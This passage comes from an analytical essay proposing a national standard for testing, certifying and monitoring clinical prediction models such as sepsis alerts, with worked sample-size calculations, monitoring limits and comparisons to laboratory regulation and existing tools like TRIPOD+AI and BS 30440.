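For each use, the standard would have to name the outcome, such as Sepsis-3 for a ward alert, and publish a program that computes it, because two programmers can turn the same written definition into different labels. The program should come with invented patient records whose correct labels are known, including difficult cases such as an antibiotic recorded with a date but no time. Hospitals could use these records to find labeling errors before testing any model.

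The model should use only information that staff could see at the moment of prediction, and the main results should count only predictions made before staff acted. The standard must therefore list which actions count. Kamran and colleagues counted orders for fluids, while Wong and colleagues counted only antibiotics, cultures and lactate tests. Warning times should also be measured up to the point when staff acted. At Oregon Health & Science University, Wong and colleagues found that the median alert came 10.3 hours before sepsis but only 3.4 hours before the first sign that staff had recognised it. The shorter figure is closer to the time an alert could save.

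Patients the model cannot score in time should count as missed cases. At Michigan, counting them this way would have lowered the second Epic model's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

Standardizing the definition does not remove its flaws, such as Sepsis-3's dependence on how often doctors order cultures. Clinicians could look for missed cases by reviewing a random sample of charts without a sepsis label. If they found none in 600 charts, the rate of missed sepsis among unlabeled charts would probably be below 0.5%. Reviewing that many charts takes a lot of time, so the standard might require it at only a few hospitals in each region.

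### What a test report has to show

A test report should give the model's AUROC and calibration, along with its sensitivity, PPV, warning time and number of alerts a day at the threshold the hospital intends to use. The number of alerts determines the workload. Figures from Tuttle and colleagues imply that Epic's general model would have flagged about 58 patients a day across the three Tufts hospitals, of whom about eight developed sepsis. Staff may respond to every alert or only once per patient, so the report should count both alerts and flagged patients, and apply the hospital's own rule for silencing repeat alerts.

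It should also give results for subgroups, since a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. At Tufts, the model's performance depended heavily on age:

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

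Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays, more than half of the sepsis cases and about 60% of the false alerts. The overall AUROC of 0.86 therefore gives a poor idea of how the model performs for the patients who most need it.

### Setting a pass mark

Researchers often call a model validated if its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Van Calster and colleagues object that such cut-offs have no scientific basis. A better pass mark would depend on what staff will tolerate, and net benefit is a measure that includes this:

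net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × z/(1 − z)) / number of patients

Here z is the lowest risk at which staff would want an alert. If they would accept up to nine false alarms to find one case, z is 10%, and each false alarm offsets one ninth of the benefit of a true one. Net benefit is above zero exactly when the PPV is above z, so a model would need a PPV above 10% to pass at this hospital.

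The national standard could specify the calculation and let each hospital choose z within a published range. A hospital could still pass by raising its alert threshold until only the most obvious patients triggered alerts, so the certificate would have to show sensitivity beside the PPV. The count of true alerts should also exclude patients whom staff were already treating, because an alert adds nothing for them.

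### Results for every test site

An average across test sites does not tell a new hospital what to expect. For the covid-19 model tested in 16 countries, Van Calster and colleagues give an average AUROC of 0.77, but the figure in a new group of patients would probably lie anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. This kind of range is called a prediction interval:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true results between sites, SE is the uncertainty in the average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of sites shrinks. Epic's second model had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. With only four sites, t is about 4.3, and the interval for a fifth system runs from 0.65 to the maximum of 1. Ten systems with the same average and spread would give an interval of about 0.76 to 0.98.

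A standard should therefore require testing at ten or more sites that the developer did not choose and that supplied no training data. The sites should include small and rural hospitals, because most published tests come from academic centres. The certificate should list each site's results alongside the interval, so that a hospital can look for sites that resemble it.

### A list of inputs that software can check

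For each model input, the developer should publish the standard code, the unit, the plausible range, which timestamp to use, and what the model assumes when the value is missing. These specifications should refer to a common data model such as OMOP, or CLIF for intensive care. The developer could still keep the model's parameters secret.

If the list is machine-readable, a hospital can check its own data against it automatically. Software would flag a blood glucose of 5.6 (in mmol/L) where the model expects about 100 (in mg/dL). The list should also give the percentage of patients at the training hospitals who had each input measured. If 20% of those patients had a lactate test and 90% of the new hospital's patients do, the test means something different there and the model may need refitting.

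American clinical laboratories use another check that a standard could copy. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, staff must run control materials each day they test patients. Tests that give a number generally need two controls of different concentrations. If the controls fail, the laboratory may not report patients' results.

A hospital could test its prediction model with control patients, which are invented records with known correct scores. It would run them through its software every day and after every upgrade, and switch off the alerts if a score came out wrong. Each time it retrained the model, it would need to recalculate the correct scores outside the live system. These tests can detect wrong units, missing inputs and software faults, but not whether the scores predict sepsis or whether the hospital left out the kidney ward's separate catheter records.

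### The local acceptance test

Before staff see any alerts, the hospital would test the model on its own patients in four steps:

1. Staff map the hospital's data to the list of inputs and run the control patients.
2. They score past patients, label them with the standard's program, and compare the results with the range on the certificate.
3. Clinicians choose an alert threshold from these results.
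4. The model runs silently on current patients, and the hospital measures the PPV at that threshold.

The silent run can expose information leaks that the test on past patients would miss. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, also recommends silent testing before use, as well as change control and periodic revalidation.

### How many cases the test needs

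Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest that the 95% confidence interval for a measure such as sensitivity should be no more than 10 points wide. That means estimating it to within 5 points either way. The number of cases required is

cases = s × (1 − s) / SE²

where s is the expected sensitivity and SE is 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255. For a sensitivity of 80%, this is 0.16/0.00065, or about 246 patients with the outcome. The result is close to an older rule of thumb in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, which is at least 100 patients with the outcome and preferably more than 250.

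A hospital with 280 sepsis cases a year will see 246 in under 11 months. A hospital with 80 cases a year needs about three years, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. After one year, the smaller hospital could only say that the model's sensitivity was probably between 71% and 89%.

The smaller hospital can measure its PPV much sooner, because the precision of that estimate depends on the number of alerts. Suppose the model catches 64 of the hospital's 80 cases each year and also raises 256 false alerts. The PPV is 20%, and the hospital needs 246 alerts to estimate it to within 5 points, which takes about nine months. If the hospital only wants to know whether the PPV is above its pass mark of 10%, about 62 alerts are enough, which takes ten weeks.

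Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a more general method in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*. They calculated how much a new study would improve the choice between using a model, treating everyone and treating no one. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, informing that choice required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

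The shortcut fails for borderline models. If the true PPV were 12%, the smaller hospital would need about 1,000 alerts, or almost two years of data, to show that the PPV was above 10%. The shortcut also leaves sensitivity uncertain, and the hospital needs help from others to estimate it.

Pooling test results across a region would help. Each hospital would send only its counts of true alerts, false alerts, missed cases and correctly unflagged patients. Since no patient records would leave the hospital, this would avoid most of the legal barriers to pooling training data. Ten hospitals with 80 cases a year each would together have 246 in under four months. They would all have to use the same version of the model and the same outcome program, and the pooled average might still be wrong for any one hospital.

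A standard can account for those differences by using earlier results from similar hospitals. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use earlier results to plan a study, then judge the model on the new patients alone. A standard could also combine the earlier results with the new data. If earlier tests were precise and showed how much sensitivity varied between similar hospitals, they would provide as much information as 0.16/(standard deviation of sensitivity)² local cases.

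| Standard deviation of sensitivity between similar hospitals | Evidence is worth | Local cases still needed | Time at 80 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 178 cases | 68 | 0.9 years |
| 5 points | 64 cases | 182 | 2.3 years |
| 10 points | 16 cases | 230 | 2.9 years |

Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of time only when the model performs consistently across sites. This is another reason for certificates to show how much performance varies between sites.

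A shared testing service could do work for which a small hospital has no staff, such as running the outcome program and calculating the results, though it would not give the hospital more cases. It could also check for errors. ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, proposes continuing external assessment of AI results in laboratories, similar to the proficiency testing that laboratories already undergo. In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends every laboratory the same samples and compares their answers. A testing service could likewise send every hospital the same de-identified records and compare the labels and scores they return. A hospital whose answers differed would probably have an error in its mapping.

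### Limits that trigger action

The standard would have to specify how often the hospital repeats the tests after a model goes live and which results require action. One participant interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* asked for "essentially a car service manual", with checks of data drift and performance every three months. The laboratory rules generally require laboratories to verify a test's calibration at least every six months, and also after a complete change of reagents or the replacement of a critical part. For a prediction model, the equivalent events would include a new laboratory instrument, a change in diagnosis codes or an upgrade of the record software.

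Limits have to depend on the number of cases, because results from small samples vary by chance. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with a simulation of 100 tests, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The model was well calibrated in the population, but the calibration curves from the tests varied widely.

The simplest measure to monitor is the ratio of observed to predicted cases, which should be close to 1. Whittle and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in this ratio. With a sepsis rate of 4%, it leads to the following quarterly limits, the inner set at about two standard errors and the outer set at three:

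| Sepsis cases expected in a quarter | Investigate if the ratio is | Suspend if the ratio is |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | below 0.79 or above 1.26 | below 0.70 or above 1.42 |
| 20 | below 0.65 or above 1.54 | below 0.52 or above 1.93 |

A sound model would fall outside the inner limits in about one of every 20 quarters, and outside the outer limits in about one of every 370. EuroSCORE would have clearly failed in 2011. For a heart unit with 400 operations, it would have predicted about 30 deaths when about 11 would have occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.37.

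A ratio outside the inner limits should trigger an investigation, not an automatic recalibration, because a low ratio may mean that staff are responding to alerts and preventing cases. The hospital can recalibrate if its patients have changed, but if an input is broken, it should repair that first. If the ratio falls outside the outer limits, the hospital should return the model to silent mode or to its last certified version until it finds the cause. Small hospitals have such wide limits that they would miss a moderate decline, so the certifier should also monitor the combined results of all hospitals using the same version.

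### Someone to answer for the model

Each model needs a person at the hospital with the authority to switch it off. In laboratories, the director has this role and must approve, sign and date every procedure before staff use it. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics* describes a proposal to oversee clinical AI in the same way. Its supporters, including Daniel Herman, who directs a hospital laboratory, argue that laboratory regulation works because one person is accountable.

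The standard would also need to define an incident, because a model can miss a sepsis case while working as designed. Hospitals should report results outside the outer limits, input errors that affected live scores, unexpected stops in alerts, and any patient harm to which the model may have contributed.

According to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, the guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reporting. A national standard could make reporting a condition of certification. Each report would include the model's version and threshold so that the certifier could warn other hospitals running the same version. The certifier could withhold the reporting hospital's name from the public, but would need to know it to investigate.

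### What existing tools supply

No one would have to write all of this from nothing. Three published tools and the laboratory rules cover parts of it.

| Tool | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | A checklist of 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report | Rules for how to do the study or how well the model must perform |
| PROBAST+AI | 34 questions for judging whether a model's development and testing were sound | Evidence from the hospital that will use the model |
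| BS 30440 | 18 criteria that an outside auditor can check, from a product's conception to its monitoring | A fixed outcome and test for each use |
| US laboratory rules | Central clearance, local verification, daily controls and an accountable director | Sample sizes, and a way to test a prediction against a known answer on the day |

The TRIPOD+AI checklist, which Collins, Moons and colleagues developed through two survey rounds and a consensus meeting (*TRIPOD+AI statement*, 2024), would be a good template for the test report. It covers the outcome, the time horizon, the inputs, subgroup results and any updating of the model. But it lets each research team choose its own outcome and horizon, and requires the team to report differences between hospitals only if it examined them. A study could also follow the whole checklist and find that the model is useless. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*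 (2025) adds a way to score how completely a study follows the checklist.

With PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an assessor judges the quality of a prediction model study. The assessor checks whether the researchers determined the outcome without using the model's inputs. Epic's evaluation of its first sepsis model would have done badly on this, because antibiotic orders were an input and also helped determine when sepsis began. Other questions cover sample size, data leakage and whether each input would be available when the model is used. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use the tool when they review software as a medical device. However, the answers depend on the assessor's judgement, and a sound study at ten hospitals does not show that another hospital has mapped its data correctly.

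BS 30440, a British standard from 2023, is the only one of the three published tools that leads to a certificate. The developer collects evidence for each criterion and an external auditor examines it (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, 2023). Hospitals can require certification from their suppliers (BSI, *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare*, 2023). The standard covers products outside the medical device rules, such as tools for planning staff and beds, and includes criteria on fairness, human factors and carbon emissions. It is therefore too general to specify a sepsis definition. A national standard could use it as a framework and add a technical annex for each type of prediction.

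The laboratory rules offer the best model for dividing the work, because the maker does most of it for a standard product and anyone who changes the product takes on more. A laboratory that buys an unmodified, FDA-cleared test has to show that its accuracy, precision and range of measurable results are comparable to the manufacturer's, and check that the manufacturer's normal ranges suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies a test or develops its own has to establish these properties itself, along with others such as interference from other substances.

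Laboratory rules do not specify the sample size or study design for local verification, a laboratory specialist told CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists. Prediction models also have no equivalent of a blood sample with a known glucose level. For a sepsis model, the right answer is known only once the patient does or does not develop sepsis. Herman and Reece (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, draw on laboratory regulation for their own proposal, but warn that its balance between safety and innovation is fragile.

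### What the certificate should cover

The hardest question is what to certify when every hospital can have its own version of a model. A national standard could certify a fixed model, a training procedure, or the hospital's process for managing models.

A certificate for a fixed model is the easiest to understand because every hospital uses the same parameters, so each new test adds evidence about the same product. Epic's general model reached an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts without local training, which suggests that a fixed model can work. But the certificate would no longer apply once a hospital retrained the model, and forbidding retraining would sometimes do harm. For example, it would have ruled out South Shore Hospital's local emergency admission model, which far outperformed models from elsewhere.

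A certificate for the hospital's process covers every version of a model, including models the hospital built itself. The Joint Commission already offers one, but the certificate does not show how well any particular model performs.

A middle option is to certify a training procedure. The procedure would specify the inputs, the outcome, the algorithm, the minimum number of cases and the tests that each new version must pass. The developer would apply it separately at, say, 20 hospitals, training on earlier patients and testing on later ones. The certificate would show the range of results from the 20 local models, alongside the general model's results on the same patients. A hospital considering retraining could see how often it helped and by how much.

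The developer should also repeat the training with smaller samples to find the sample size below which training is no longer worthwhile. Riley and colleagues did something similar when they simulated a 10-parameter model. A model with more parameters would probably need more cases.

No published study of a sepsis model has done all of this. The closest regulatory precedent is FDA's predetermined change control plan, although FDA does not normally see each hospital's results.

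A good procedure can still produce a bad version, for example if a hospital maps an input wrongly. The standard should therefore certify the general model and the training procedure together, and require every hospital to pass the local test. The certificate would respond to changes as follows:

| What changes | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| The hospital moves the threshold or recalibrates | It remains valid once the hospital has measured the PPV and calibration again |
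| The hospital refits the model by the certified procedure with enough cases | It covers the new version if that version beats the general model on later local patients |
| The hospital refits with too few cases | It covers only the general model |
| The hospital adds an input or changes the outcome or algorithm | It lapses, and the hospital has to test the result as its own model |
| The vendor releases a new general model | The vendor applies for a new certificate, and hospitals can keep the old version until its certificate expires |

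A small hospital would need a long time to show that a retrained model outperforms the general one. Suppose retraining raised the PPV from 14.5% to 20%, the difference between the untrained model at Tufts and the trained one at Mass General Brigham, while both versions caught 60% of cases. Showing that this gain was not due to chance would take about 360 alerts from each version, or slightly fewer because both score the same patients. A hospital with 280 cases a year would reach that number in about five months, and one with 80 cases a year in about 18 months. Most small hospitals would therefore keep the certified general model and recalibrate it, an approach the experiments on training also support.

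### Cost, rigidity and false reassurance

Critics would first object to the cost of such a standard. Thousands of hospitals would have to map data, run silent tests and produce quarterly figures. Swaminathan and colleagues already consider separate validation at each hospital too slow and expensive. Small developers would struggle to arrange tests at ten or more sites, and some hospitals might stop using a useful model because they could not afford to certify it.

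Shared programs for labels and measures would remove much of the repeated work, and a testing service could handle most of the rest. The standard could match its demands to the risk, as laboratory rules do. A pregnancy test can be done at home, but a heart attack test requires verification and monitoring wherever staff use it. Similarly, a model that predicts missed appointments might need only a published test report. New developers could receive a provisional certificate for a few hospitals and collect the remaining evidence there. These measures would reduce the burden but not remove it, and somebody would have to pay for the testing service. The evidence that sepsis alerts save lives is so thin that nobody knows how much patients would lose if the models were switched off.

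A fixed standard could also hold back better methods. Epic built its first sepsis model before Sepsis-3 existed, and a standard written at that time would have required an older definition. Developers would design their models to do well on the official test, even where another outcome would be more useful to clinicians. Generative models such as Epic's Curiosity pose another problem because one model can predict hundreds of outcomes. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in BS 30440. It assumes that suppliers know how their models were designed, but those who build on a general-purpose model may not.

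The standard could handle new outcome definitions by giving each one a version number and a review date. If hospitals stored every score and the data behind the labels, they could recalculate the results under a new definition without repeating the silent run. A general model could hold a separate certificate for each use, so that its certificate for readmission would not cover sepsis. Developers could still tune their models to the test, which is a reason to choose outcomes carefully and to add a second definition where the first depends heavily on what doctors order.

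The hardest objection to answer is that a certificate could make people trust a model too much. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated, but a certificate suggests that one has been. A hospital might stop looking for problems, and a doctor might be slower to question a low score. A standard that tested only how well models predict could also certify hundreds of models that change nothing for patients.

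A national standard would need, among other things, to issue certificates that report dated results instead of a seal of approval. Each certificate would list the hospital, the model version, the threshold, the positive predictive value, the sensitivity with its margin of error, and an expiry date. It would also state whether any trial had shown that patients did better when the model was used, which no trial has shown for most current models.

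The standard could also help researchers learn whether a model's alerts reduce deaths. Hospitals that adopted a certified model could switch on its alerts at different times, in random order, while the model ran silently at hospitals where alerts were still off. The hospitals would already be using the same outcome program and reporting to the same certifier, so researchers could compare deaths among similar patients with and without alerts at far lower cost than in a separate trial.
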